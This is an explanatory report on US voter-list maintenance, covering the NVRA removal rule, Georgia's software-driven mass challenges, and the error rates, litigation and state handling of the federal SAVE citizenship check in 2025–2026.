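A state may cancel a registration if the voter confirms the move in writing. Otherwise it must send a forwardable notice with a prepaid reply card, and may remove the voter only if they neither answer nor vote by the time two federal general elections have passed. This takes between two and four years, depending on when the notice goes out. States usually mark the registration inactive in the meantime. An inactive voter can still vote, but may get no official election mail and may face extra identity checks.

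This rule still lets officials act when a person doesn't reply, but voting also counts as a reply. Under it, the 9,000 or so people who turned up at their old Wisconsin addresses would have corrected the error by voting. The rule gives less protection to eligible people who vote only occasionally.

Indiana's law would have let counties act on a Crosscheck match without the wait. A federal court blocked the law in 2018, and a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld that order in August 2019, according to the ACLU's *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson*.

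The Supreme Court had considered the rule a year earlier in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), a case about how much evidence a state needs before it sends the notice. Ohio sent notices to people who had not voted for two years, without any record suggesting that they had moved. If they didn't reply and didn't vote for four more years, Ohio canceled their registrations. The challengers relied on the Act's ban on removing people for failing to vote.

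The Court ruled 5–4 for Ohio. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, read the law as forbidding states to remove voters solely for not voting. Ohio also relied on the unanswered notice, which Congress had made part of the test. In his view, it was up to Congress to decide whether an unanswered notice is good evidence that someone has moved.

Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the card added almost nothing, because most people throw such mail away. Ohio sent about 1.5 million notices in 2012. About 60,000 people replied that they had moved and 235,000 that they had not, while more than a million didn't answer.

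The Wisconsin study came out three years later and supports Breyer on the factual point, since most of the people it could identify as wrongly flagged had also ignored their cards. It doesn't bear on Alito's reading of the statute. Ohio's procedure was riskier than Wisconsin's in one respect. Most people on ERIC's list had moved, so most of those who didn't reply had moved too. Ohio flagged people for not voting for two years, which is a much weaker sign of a move, and a list that starts with more eligible people will have more of them among those who never reply.

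### Private software and mass challenges in Georgia

State officials produced the lists in all these cases, but in Georgia private citizens can also produce their own. A 2021 state law lets them challenge an unlimited number of registrations, and activists have filed challenges by the thousands, often using software that compares the voter roll with public records. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (2026) cites a Brennan Center finding that Georgia accounted for nearly half of the more than 185,000 challenges filed nationwide in 2024.

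One of these programs was EagleAI, created by Rick Richards, a retired doctor from Augusta. In June 2024, he and another man challenged 800 voters before the election board in Forsyth County, north of Atlanta. The Brennan Center found that very few of the challenges filed nationwide that year led to a voter's removal, although they caused a lot of work for officials and trouble for voters. Richards complained that the county boards had not seriously considered the evidence and "just denied it". Columbia County, where he lives, signed a one-year, $2,000 contract for EagleAI, but its elections director said the county never used the software and ended the contract.

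By 2026 Richards was promoting a successor called ELLY, which draws on more than 20 sources, including obituaries, property tax records and address changes. It doesn't have Social Security numbers, license numbers or full dates of birth, so it has even less identifying information than Crosscheck had. Under the coincidence formula, having only the year of birth reduces the 18,250 possible dates to 50 possible years, so the 3,000 people with one name would form about 90,000 matching pairs instead of 246. Addresses can rule out many of these pairs, but they go out of date, and rolls are often checked for that reason.

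Anne Dover, the elections director in Cherokee County, tested ELLY against official records. It flagged her spouse as possibly having voted twice and a county board member's wife as possibly dead. Dover also checked 50 voters it listed at nonresidential addresses and found those listings wrong too. Richards accepts that the program produces wrong flags. He says it "surfaces discrepancies" and officials decide what to do about them, much as Texas said of its citizenship lists.

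In Georgia, though, officials who received the flags had mostly been unwilling to act on them. It is harder for a county to refuse when a state office sends the flags. In June 2026 an investigator for the State Election Board sent Chatham County about 220 registrations that ELLY had identified and wrote "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL". Critics quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia State Election Board tests limits ahead of midterms* (2026) doubt that the board has any legal role in this work.

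A county can make the same kind of mistake without private software. Before the November 2026 election, Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, classified more than 7,000 voters as "challenged" because property records listed their addresses as nonresidential, and mailed about 7,000 letters telling people to attend a hearing about where they lived. The records still showed one new apartment complex as a gas station, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Fulton County election board clears 7,000 challenged voters*. ACLU of Georgia (2026) checked 1,100 of the addresses and found that hundreds were houses, apartments or mixed-use buildings.

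The flag would have been weak evidence of ineligibility even if the property records had been right, since Georgia law doesn't require voters to live in a residential building. After civil rights lawyers intervened, the county agreed to let the voters cast regular ballots.

The following month, activists tried using ELLY against votes already cast. Max Clavijo, a member of the Forsyth County election board, used data Richards had given him to challenge dozens of midterm ballots, including four from voters who were supposedly dead. ProPublica's *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* found that all four were alive. The rest of the board had the same data and rejected the challenge.

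## The federal SAVE citizenship check: how it works and how often it is wrong

SAVE, the federal citizenship check, can search by Social Security number, so it is much less likely to pick the wrong person than Crosscheck, which confused people with one another because it often had only a name and birth date to match. SAVE's errors resemble those of the Texas list of 2019, in that it finds the right person's record, but the record may date from before that person became a citizen.

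Congress created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 so that benefit offices could check the immigration status of noncitizen applicants. For nearly forty years it mainly searched the immigration records of the Department of Homeland Security and its predecessor, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Cir. 2026). Offices looked up one person at a time and usually had to supply an identifier issued by Homeland Security, such as an alien registration number. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so SAVE ordinarily couldn't confirm their citizenship.

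States began using SAVE to check voters in 2005, but it was poorly suited to the task because voter registration forms don't ask for immigration numbers and states had to pay for the searches.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give state and local election officials free access to systems for checking citizenship. The department launched a new version of SAVE on May 22. An election office could now upload its entire voter roll and search by full Social Security number or the last four digits. The new version could also confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that David Jennings, a senior official at the agency that runs SAVE, said on a video call that his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

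SAVE queries of all kinds grew from about 25 million in fiscal year 2024 to 200 million in 2025. Judge Katsas, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, said 27 states ran about 60 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026. The number of voters checked is probably smaller, since a state can check the same person more than once. By early 2026, seven states with a combined total of about 35 million registered voters had published results. SAVE had identified roughly 4,200 of those voters as non-citizens, or about one in 8,300, including people it flagged wrongly.

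### How a search runs

An election office uploads a spreadsheet of voters' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to SAVE. SAVE passes these details to the Social Security Administration, which looks for them in its master file of people with Social Security numbers.

Judge Sooknanan (2026), who heard the challenge to the new system in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, listed the information a check returns. Social Security reports whether the number, name and birth date each match its file, and whether the person has died. It also sends a letter code for citizenship, such as "A" for a US citizen or "B" for a non-citizen who may work in the country. For records with no code, Social Security can report that the person was born abroad, which doesn't settle whether they are a citizen now.

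If the Social Security record lists the voter as a citizen, SAVE reports that and the search ends. If the record suggests that the voter may not be a citizen, the next step depends on whether SAVE has a Homeland Security identifier for that person, either from the election office or from the Social Security file. With an identifier, SAVE automatically searches other federal systems. If these don't confirm citizenship either, Homeland Security staff search further records by hand. SAVE can then report that the voter is a citizen, give another status such as lawful permanent resident, or return a request for documents.

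Without an identifier, the search ends after the Social Security check. SAVE then prompts the election office to resubmit the case with an immigration number, but Sooknanan notes that the office probably doesn't have one.

This is a serious weakness, because Homeland Security's own records are the best place to find out whether someone has naturalized. Around the end of 2025, an official at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the branch of Homeland Security that runs SAVE, told Missouri that the department's files held some of the most accurate citizenship information. But SAVE couldn't search those files without an identifier, the official said, and staff couldn't always find one. The official said improvements might take until March.

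By then the agency had added passport data. The State Department issues passports almost exclusively to citizens, so a passport record can confirm the citizenship of a naturalized voter whose Social Security record is outdated. It can't help citizens who have never had a passport. States that checked their rolls before the agency added this data may have received considerably longer lists of flagged voters than they would have afterward.

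### Why SAVE misses some citizens

Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they naturalize, often because they need one to work. They don't have to tell the Social Security Administration when they become citizens, and the agency may learn of the change only if they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. A naturalized citizen who has done neither can therefore stay listed as a non-citizen indefinitely.

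The old entry usually does no harm within Social Security, because a change of citizenship doesn't necessarily affect a person's benefits. The agency cautioned that its citizenship information was accurate for its own programs but might not be current for other uses. Homeland Security also warned, in internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, that shortfalls in the Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results". The July review came about two months after the new system began running.

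Correcting a Social Security record in advance can be difficult. One League of Women Voters member, a Virginia citizen called J. Doe 6 in court papers, tried to update theirs before the November 2025 elections and failed.

People who became citizens through a parent can be even harder to find. A child with a green card who lives with a parent normally becomes a citizen automatically when that parent naturalizes. The family doesn't have to apply for a certificate in the child's name, so the child may have no naturalization record. Years later, Social Security and Homeland Security may still list that person as a green card holder. A passport may be the only federal record showing that the person is a citizen.

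The old SAVE also had gaps. Sooknanan cites an appeals court ruling on an Arizona law that required officials to use the system. The judges accepted evidence that SAVE might lack up-to-date naturalization records. But a search that began with an immigration number went straight to the department that naturalizes people, while a bulk search begins with an agency that has no particular reason to know who has been naturalized.

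### How many flags were wrong

Nobody has checked a random sample of SAVE's flags against independent evidence of citizenship, so there is no reliable national estimate of how often they are wrong. The best evidence comes from counties in Texas and Missouri, compiled by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

| County | Voters flagged | Later shown to be citizens or dropped from the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
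| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Erath, Texas | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The two news organizations surveyed the 177 Texas counties with flagged voters. They got data from 97 that had either looked for proof of citizenship in driver's license records or written to the voters to ask for it. In those counties, more than 5% of the people SAVE had identified as non-citizens turned out to be citizens.

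That 5% is a minimum, possibly far below the true rate, because it leaves out citizens who didn't answer a letter and whose proof of citizenship no one had found in the license records. Several county officials said they had not thought to ask the license agency, so they may have missed proof that the state already held.

SAVE flagged 84 voters in Denton County, north of Dallas. Twelve proved that they were citizens, and another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not. The county had no clear answer for the remaining 58, so the share of flags that were wrong could be anywhere from 14% (12 of 84), if all 58 were non-citizens, to 83% (70 of 84), if all 58 were citizens.

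Among the 26 people whose status was clear, 46% were citizens, but these people were not a random sample, so the other 58 may differ. Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, had a "gut feeling" that most of the people on the list were citizens. He would be right if at least 31 of the other 58 were citizens.

The figures for Travis County, which includes Austin, conflict. In December 2025 the county learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters (11%) had proved their citizenship to the state's license agency. Sooknanan cites an investigation that put the share at 25%, or about 24 people. She took that percentage from the plaintiffs' complaint and relied on it because Texas had not disputed it. The count of 11 is better evidence of what the license records showed, since it has a named source and a date. Either figure would be a minimum for the share of the county's flags that were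 wrong, because the agency's records would miss citizens who registered by mail and never gave it proof.

At first, Missouri ran only about 6,000 voters through SAVE, all of whom it had some reason to think might not be citizens. In early November the federal agency told Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had identified as non-citizens were citizens, and sent corrected results. Missouri sent its counties lists based on the corrected data.

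Those lists still had many errors. In Boone County, clerk Brianna Lennon looked up the second person on her list and found the initials of one of her staff on the registration form. The employee had helped the man register at his naturalization ceremony. In January the state sent shorter lists. Boone County's fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133.

The state didn't say what had prompted the January cuts, but the passport data is the most likely explanation. A federal official had already cited that data to explain why one Missouri voter was listed as a non-citizen in the October search but as a citizen in a later one. The shorter lists may still include citizens, and a spokesperson for Missouri's secretary of state said the lists might not be final.

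Together, the two Missouri counties' lists shrank by 78%, whereas Texas counties had found 5% of their flags to be wrong. Much of this gap probably reflects how each state found its errors. New results cleared the Missouri voters, so they didn't have to do anything, while in Texas someone usually had to reply to a letter, or a county had to think of asking the license agency. Texas had also uploaded its roll by September, so its list probably predates the passport data. One sign of this is that officials in Randall County, Texas, used license records to confirm that one in five voters on their list had a US passport.

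Missouri's choice of whom to check may also have affected the result, though it's hard to say in which direction. Voters selected because they might be foreign-born would include a higher share of naturalized citizens than the whole roll, but probably a higher share of non-citizens too.

### What an accuracy rate for manual checks measures

Readers can easily mistake an accuracy rate for Homeland Security's manual checks for the share of flags that are correct. Even if the manual checks were 98% accurate, many flags could still be wrong.

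Suppose staff review 1,000 cases, report 900 as citizens and 100 as non-citizens, and make 20 mistakes. Their accuracy rate is 98%. But if every mistake was reporting a citizen as a non-citizen, 20 of the 100 flags are wrong. The accuracy rate includes the 900 correct clearances, which never reach an election office as flags.

The rate also leaves out cases that no one reviewed. When SAVE has no Homeland Security identifier for a voter, the search can end before staff see it. This could happen to a naturalized citizen with an old Social Security record and no identifier on file, and even perfect accuracy on the manual checks would not show how often it does.

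### The agency's defense

Brian Broderick, who runs the verification division at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, acknowledged to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that SAVE can't always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He denied that the launch was reckless or untested. He said the agency confirms citizenship where it can and leaves states to decide whether a person stays on the roll.

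Government lawyers similarly wrote in their *Reply in support of emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay* (2026) that a search by Social Security number returns one of three answers: the person is a citizen, the person has died, or SAVE needs more information. A request for more information isn't a false statement about anyone. If states treated it as a finding that the voter was not a citizen, the government could reasonably blame the states for the mistake.

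However, the agency itself encourages states to put the burden on the voter. Under its template agreement, election offices are to contact the voter for proof of citizenship whenever SAVE returns anything other than "U.S. citizen". Besides the three answers, SAVE can return a specific non-citizen status when a search reaches the immigration databases. At least some voters received letters with much firmer wording. Texas told one naturalized citizen that SAVE records showed she was not a US citizen.

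Broderick has also said that voters whom SAVE identifies as non-citizens are referred to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation. The department therefore acts on the flags itself, so it seems to do more than supply a tool.

SAVE does find people who should not be registered. The 14 Denton County voters had said on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers registered them anyway. Clerks in several other Texas counties found similar cases. Some voters told the clerks that they had misunderstood the eligibility question when getting a driver's license. It isn't clear whether any of the people registered by mistake had voted. Counties have good reason to look for cases like these, although in Denton the forms alone would have revealed them.

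### What the court case was about

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration in September 2025. In November, Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the new system while the case went on. She wrote in *League of Women Voters* that she doubted the changes were lawful, but the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable injury.

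By the following year the plaintiffs could cite four naturalized citizens in Texas whom the state had asked for proof of citizenship after a SAVE search. Two sent it and kept their registrations. The other two lost theirs and had not regained them when they gave their statements to the court. This evidence mattered because a federal court can hear a case only if someone has suffered an injury or faces an imminent one, a requirement called standing.

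The government replied that only a small proportion of voters were naturalized citizens with outdated records. Sooknanan called this a red herring, since an organization needs only one injured member to have standing. She was right about the law, but her ruling on standing is therefore little evidence of how often SAVE is wrong, because four wrong flags are enough whether they come from a list of ten people or ten million.

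On June 22, 2026, Judge Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs and set the new system aside, mostly on privacy grounds. The Social Security Act forbids officials to disclose Social Security numbers, and records that identify their holders, if an agency obtained or maintains them under a law passed since October 1990. The government argued that immigration laws authorized the sharing despite this rule, but did not argue that the new SAVE complied with it. Sooknanan disagreed that immigration laws authorized the sharing.

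She also found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies share personal records. People had given Social Security their details to get a number, and she held that using those details to check voters was not compatible with that purpose. The agencies should also have announced the change and invited comments at least thirty days beforehand. Homeland Security published its notice in October 2025, about five months after the launch, and made the new system effective immediately. She concluded that it was arbitrary to make the change without first considering comments or the people who had relied on the old arrangement.

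Sooknanan wrote that the agencies had knowingly used unreliable citizenship data and that states were removing citizens from voter rolls because of it. But she did not rule on the claims that dealt with accuracy most directly, because the other violations were enough to resolve the case. In those claims, the plaintiffs argued that SAVE did not meet the Privacy Act's requirement that agencies keep records accurate and current enough to be fair to the people concerned. She also did not calculate what share of flags were wrong or say how low that share would have to be.

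If Congress authorized the sharing and the agencies gave proper notice, much of the legal objection would disappear, but a naturalized citizen's Social Security record would be just as outdated. A final victory for the government on privacy also would not show that its flags were reliable.

### The appeals

Sooknanan's order soon conflicted with one from another court. Florida and three other states had sued Homeland Security in 2024 to demand improvements to SAVE. They settled in late 2025, and the settlement required the department to provide searches by Social Security number and in bulk. When Homeland Security switched off both features to comply with Sooknanan's ruling, the states went back to the federal court in northern Florida. On July 7, 2026, that court ordered the department to restore them for the four states.

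The court was enforcing an agreement that Homeland Security had signed voluntarily, and did not consider whether the new SAVE was lawful. The League and the privacy group appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida.

Meanwhile, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to pause Sooknanan's order during its appeal. The court refused on September 4, by two votes to one. Much of its opinion concerns timing, because the government did not argue until it had lost that the new SAVE complied with the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule. Sooknanan had invited it to submit those arguments to her properly, but it went straight to the appeals court. The majority declined to grant emergency relief on arguments that no court had fully examined.

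The judges briefly considered the arguments anyway. The first was that Social Security's records fell outside the rule because the agency had issued numbers since the 1930s and collected citizenship information since the 1970s. Katsas, dissenting, found this persuasive, citing the 1935 law behind Social Security numbers and a 1972 law requiring the agency to ask applicants for evidence of citizenship. The majority answered that Social Security adds new entries to its files over time, some because of later laws. The government had not shown which entries SAVE used or what law they came under.

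The second argument was that SAVE disclosed only a person's citizenship or death, not their Social Security number. But when a state supplies the last four digits, Social Security sends Homeland Security the other five. The majority also thought that confirming a number might amount to disclosing it. If an agency confirms that a particular number belongs to a particular person, whoever asked now knows this for certain.

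On standing, the majority relied on two citizens in Louisiana and Virginia who said Social Security still listed them as non-citizens. Neither had yet been flagged, but the judges considered the risk real because both states had agreed to use the new SAVE and because of what had already happened in Texas. The judges noted the agencies' own warnings about the data but did not measure how often the data was wrong either.

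The majority acknowledged that some checks, including those for commercial driver's licenses and certain housing benefits, would be slower without the new features. But the older version of SAVE was still available, and the 90-day rule already barred states from systematic voter removals before the November election. The government had cited that rule in 2025 to argue that the plaintiffs faced no imminent harm.

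Four days later the government went to the Supreme Court. On September 25 the Court put Sooknanan's order on hold in an unsigned opinion, with Justices Jackson, Sotomayor and Kagan dissenting, according to the docket in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The hold lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court has dealt with any request to review that decision. If the Court takes the case, the hold lasts until judgment. The order is temporary, so the legality of the new SAVE remains undecided.

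The order let all participating states use the new features again. Votebeat's *Supreme Court rules in favor of Trump's SAVE system* (2026) predicted little effect on the midterms because of the 90-day rule. Election officials could still check individual voters before election day and could resume screening whole rolls afterward.

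## What state and county officials did with SAVE flags

What happens to a voter flagged by SAVE depends on the state. Missouri and Texas both received large batches of flags in the autumn of 2025. Missouri told local election officials to stop the flagged people from voting while the state checked them. Texas left the checking to its counties, which had to demand proof of citizenship within thirty days from anyone they couldn't clear.

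### Missouri suspended voters first

Missouri sent out its lists of flagged voters in November. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained the lists for seven of the ten most populous counties, which contained more than 1,200 names in total. The office of Secretary of State Denny Hoskins said it would work to verify SAVE's results. Until then, local officials were to change each flagged voter's status to temporarily prevent them from voting.

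The state planned to write to voters only after finishing its review, so people could be suspended without hearing about it. Zuzana Kocsisova, a Slovak immigrant who became a citizen in 2019, learned from a reporter that SAVE had flagged her. By then newer results had taken her off the list.

County clerks objected almost immediately. On a group call that month, they described finding neighbors, colleagues and people they had helped to register at naturalization ceremonies among the flagged voters. They also questioned whether the order was legal. In St. Louis, the Board of Election Commissioners followed an attorney's advice not to change anyone's eligibility. Hoskins's spokesperson said state law lets officials change a voter's status during an investigation, for example when there are signs that the person has moved. The laws she cited don't directly mention investigations into citizenship.

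In early December about 70 clerks, both Republicans and Democrats, wrote to Missouri House Speaker Jonathan Patterson that there were better ways than SAVE to keep non-citizens off the rolls. Clinton Jenkins, president of the clerks' association, said the state should have waited until the bugs were fixed.

In January the state sent shorter lists and told clerks to restore the voters SAVE had wrongly flagged. When reporters asked Hoskins whether it was a problem to bar people from voting before checking the flags, he said that was a "good point".

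By late September 2026, Hoskins had sent letters to about 1,000 registered voters, according to *Missouri can keep using disputed federal voter database to review eligibility* (Rivas, 2026). The state had said earlier that it would give people 90 days to respond. *Registered Boone County voters sent letters questioning their citizenship status* (Patton, 2026) reports that two of the 33 people on a spring list in Boone County asked the clerk to remove them from the roll. Their requests don't establish whether the other 31 are citizens.

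### Texas left the checking to counties

Texas sent its 2,724 flagged names to 177 counties in late October 2025, after early voting in state and local elections had begun. Secretary of State Jane Nelson's office had not reviewed SAVE's findings first.

Nelson wrote to Travis County that SAVE's data was "considered a strong match", but that she had directed counties to treat the names as weak matches so that they would investigate each one, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*. Her office had also promised the federal agency to carry out "additional verification" before anyone contacted a voter for proof. But her email said that an investigation could include notifying the voter and requesting proof, so a county could count that request as the verification that was supposed to come before it.

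The state's communication with counties was also confused. Nelson's staff told counties in an email that they should already have heard from someone with more details, but Travis County's voter registration director had heard nothing. A Wharton County official said a state employee had been directed not to tell counties about their lists during early voting.

With so little guidance, Texas counties chose different approaches:

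- Travis County held back its notices while it asked for driver's license records, which took from late October until December.
- Potter County asked the license agency too, and quickly cleared a third of its short list.
- In Anderson County, clerk Dee Wilcher said she gave people "many chances" instead of removing them as soon as the deadline passed.
- Denton County mailed notices to all 84 of its flagged voters and canceled the registrations of those who didn't answer.

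The license records were an obvious place to check for proof of citizenship. The Texas Tribune found that 193 of 565 flagged voters in seven counties had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which requires proof of citizenship to register. A department official had told legislators that its system doesn't show the voter registration question to people who aren't eligible.

Some counties also checked their own registration forms. In at least seven, including Denton, officials found a total of 94 people who had marked that they were not citizens but whom election workers had registered by mistake. County officials said none of them had ever voted.

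Many clerks disliked the list, but most counties don't seem to have resisted it. Chris McGinn, who runs the association of Texas county election officials, had been in touch with 112 counties. He told NPR that most had relied on mailed notices and that few voters had replied.

### Anthony Nel

Anthony Nel was one of the Denton County voters who lost their registration. He is a college administrator in his late twenties who moved from South Africa to Texas when he was eight. His parents became citizens when he was 16, which made him a citizen too, and he has voted regularly since he was 18. SAVE has particular trouble confirming the citizenship of people who gained it through a parent.

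AP reported that the county's letter came in a white envelope that looked to him like junk mail. His passport had expired, and he missed the thirty-day deadline while waiting for a replacement. Without a passport, he would have needed his South African birth certificate and a parent's naturalization certificate.

By December Nel had a passport to show NPR's reporter, but the county had canceled his registration. The county would have accepted a copy of the passport by email, mail or fax, but Nel didn't want to send such a sensitive document that way and had not yet had time to take it to the office.

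At that point, Denton County had canceled 56 registrations, including Nel's, because the voters hadn't answered their notices. The post office had returned five of the notices as undeliverable. Another 14 people had proved their citizenship, two more than ProPublica and the Tribune later counted. Those totals don't show that Nel was a citizen. That became known because he spoke to reporters, and the other 55 people may include more citizens.

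Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, had worried from the start about canceling citizens' registrations. He told the Tribune that he would have to do this because some notices wouldn't arrive and some voters wouldn't respond. He canceled the registrations anyway because the Secretary of State's instructions required it.

### Texas went back to its list

In March 2026 voting rights groups and some voters sued Texas for not checking the license records before it sent out the names. In April, Nelson wrote to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that runs SAVE, to raise concerns about the data. She noted that some flagged voters had given counties proof of citizenship, and asked the agency to tell her if it could now confirm that others were citizens. She also praised SAVE as "a critically important data set". By July the agency had not replied, according to The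 Texas Tribune, and Nelson was about to leave office.

Her office eventually asked the Department of Public Safety to check all 2,724 people. *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reports that in late July the state elections director, Christina Adkins, told counties to immediately reinstate any removed voters who had shown the department proof of citizenship. Adkins said most of the SAVE data agreed with the license records, according to a passage from that article quoted in Off the Kuff's *A brief note on “non-citizen” voters*. The passage also says nobody had an exact count of the citizens whose registrations counties had canceled.

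On September 15 the state announced that 578 of the flagged voters, 21% of the list, were citizens. That is about four times the share that ProPublica and the Tribune had found in their survey of counties. Both figures are minimums. KERA News' *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026) reports that SAVE had flagged 506 of the 578 because it didn't yet have their passport information when Texas ran the search.

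Texas could probably have found most of those 506 people much sooner. SAVE had passport data by December 2025, bulk searches were free, and Missouri cut its lists in January after new results came in. If Texas had repeated its search that winter, it could have cleared many of them before the March 3 primary. Instead, the directive to reinstate them reached counties seven weeks before the midterms, nearly eleven months after the state had sent out their names.

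### Other states in 2026

Other election offices acted on flags much closer to an election. Human Rights Watch (2026), an advocacy group that opposes using SAVE this way, compiled many of the figures below. This section includes Alaska because its officials made a similar decision, although their flags came from driver's license records, not SAVE.

| Place | People flagged | What officials did | Time to respond | Later cleared |
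|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | More than 1,200 in seven counties | Ordered a suspension before checking | 90 days, in later letters | 599 dropped from two counties' lists |
| Texas | 2,724 | Sent notices and canceled many who didn't answer | 30 days | 578 |
| Utah | More than 5,000 | Sent federal-only ballots to those who didn't answer | From summer until October | No count available |
| North Carolina | Nearly 1,400 | Asked for proof but let them vote | No fixed deadline reported | No count available |
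| Ohio | Total unknown | Canceled 75 registrations in September and 90 in October | None reported; boards must cancel "promptly" | No count available |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 207 | Stopped mail ballots and required provisional ones | None reported | At least 52 of the first 60 checked |
| Alaska (license records) | 3,058 | Made them inactive | No deadline reported | About 685 by early August |

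Utah combined SAVE with a separate rule requiring documents. In January 2026 its lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, said a review of the state's 2 million registered voters had found one confirmed non-citizen, who had never voted, according to Putterman (2026). But officials could not verify the citizenship of more than 5,000 voters, many of them older people who had registered when the state didn't ask for documents. The state wrote to them over the summer. In October it mailed federal-only ballots to more than 4,000 who had not replied, so they could vote for Congress but not for state or local offices. They could still get a full ballot by taking proof of citizenship to a polling place on election day, though most Utahns vote by mail.

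Not every federal-only voter has a SAVE flag, so counting them all as SAVE errors would greatly exaggerate the number of errors. Arizona has about 47,000 federal-only voters, mainly because it has required proof of citizenship for state and local elections since 2004. South Dakota has nearly 6,000 under new laws on citizenship documents and residential addresses, and some of them are federal-only just because they gave a post office box as their address. County clerks there sent letters that misstated why voters' status had changed, and officials issued corrected letters only after a lawsuit.

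North Carolina mailed its letters two days before early voting began on October 15. The state election board later confirmed that recipients could vote while it resolved their cases, and a county must hold a hearing before it cancels a challenged registration. For someone who never opens the letter, this procedure is considerably safer than the one in Texas. Human Rights Watch worried that people who did open it might think they weren't allowed to vote.

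Ohio law leaves officials much less room for delay. A law that took effect in 2026 requires the secretary of state to check the roll at least monthly, and local boards to promptly cancel the registrations of people he identifies as non-citizens. The cancellations in September and October fell within the period covered by the federal 90-day rule on systematic removals. The totals alone don't show how many of the 165 people were citizens, or how closely anyone reviewed each case.

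In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, the county recorder went further than the evidence allowed by marking 207 voters as "not eligible" after a SAVE search. They stayed on the roll but would get no mail ballot and would have to vote provisionally. The county attorney then investigated 60 of them and found that at least 52, or 87%, were citizens. Even so, the county did not restore some voters' status until the state attorney general sued and the two sides settled.

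Georgia held many flagged people in a "pending" status while it investigated them. In July the Department of Homeland Security claimed to have found about 2,500 non-citizen voters there. *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that most had only applied to register and that about 150 had voted. The state's procedure had by then kept most of these people off the active roll.

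### Alaska's inactive list

In July 2026, less than a month before Alaska's August 18 primary, Elections Director Carol Beecher told legislators that her office had moved thousands of voters to its inactive list. The office had compared the voter roll with motor vehicle records and found people who had once been recorded as non-citizens. Many had gotten a license, then become citizens, then registered to vote, as in the 2019 Texas case.

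Beecher called it a routine check that the office ran every three months, according to KTOO's *State removes 3,500 Alaskans from voter rolls* (2026). It usually produced about 200 names, and she said she was surprised to get more than 3,000. The motor vehicle agency instead called it a "nonroutine request" and said the elections office had sent it about 15,200 license and identification records in March and asked for citizenship information, according to KSL's *Alaska sends 3,000 letters asking voters to verify their citizenship*. Either way, a list about fifteen times its usual length was a strong reason to check the names before acting on them.

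In its letter, the office acknowledged that each person had claimed citizenship when registering, and asked them to affirm it again by letter, phone or email. It didn't require documents, so the demand was much lighter than in Texas. But the office made people inactive before they could answer. Inactive voters could cast only a "questioned" ballot, which officials count after verifying the voter's eligibility.

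Twenty-three legislators from both parties asked Beecher to restore everyone she had not shown to be ineligible. She declined and sent a second letter instead. By early August, about 685 people had affirmed their citizenship and more than 100 had said they were not citizens. About 350 letters had come back undeliverable, and about 1,900 people had not answered, according to KYUK's *Division of Elections keeps 1,900 Alaskans on ‘inactive noncitizen’ list, awaiting verification* (2026).

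Reinstatement could also go wrong. Jeannie McLeod, a 75-year-old from Anchorage, had changed her first name from Emily when she naturalized in 2024, but the state reinstated her under her old first name. KTOO's *23 Alaska legislators ask state to restore voters wrongfully removed* (2026) reports that when she went to the elections office, staff told her it was too late to correct the list for the primary. She could cast a questioned ballot, but she didn't trust the state to count it.

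Andrew Dunmire, a lawyer for the legislature, concluded that the delisting appeared to conflict with the federal 90-day rule, according to KYUK's *Alaska’s delisting of voters may violate federal law, Legislature’s legal advisor says* (2026). He also couldn't tell which state law the office had relied on.

### The California list

In California, the federal government supplied the flags and demanded that state officials act on them. Homeland Security said in July 2026 that California had 190,832 potential non-citizens on its rolls. Neither the department nor its secretary explained the method, according to *Fact-checking the Trump administration’s count of 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2026). An elections expert who had attended a White House briefing said the method relied on commercial data without license or Social Security numbers, which would create many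 false matches.

By mid-October the list had shrunk to 20,930 people, about a ninth of the July figure, and the government now called them "likely" non-citizens. The Justice Department demanded that officials set those voters' ballots aside and not count them until someone had verified their citizenship. On October 15 it sued California and Los Angeles County. It also warned every county that people who knowingly counted non-citizens' ballots risked becoming accomplices to a federal crime.

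California refused. State officials said the list was out of date and included eligible voters, and that pulling ballots out in the middle of an election would disrupt the count. The courts then had to act quickly:

- On October 28 Judge David Carter rejected the department's emergency request. He wrote that separating the ballots would "wreak havoc" and could cost eligible citizens their votes, and he appointed a neutral expert to test the list.
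- On October 30 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also refused to order the separation.
- On November 2, the day before the election, the Supreme Court declined to step in.

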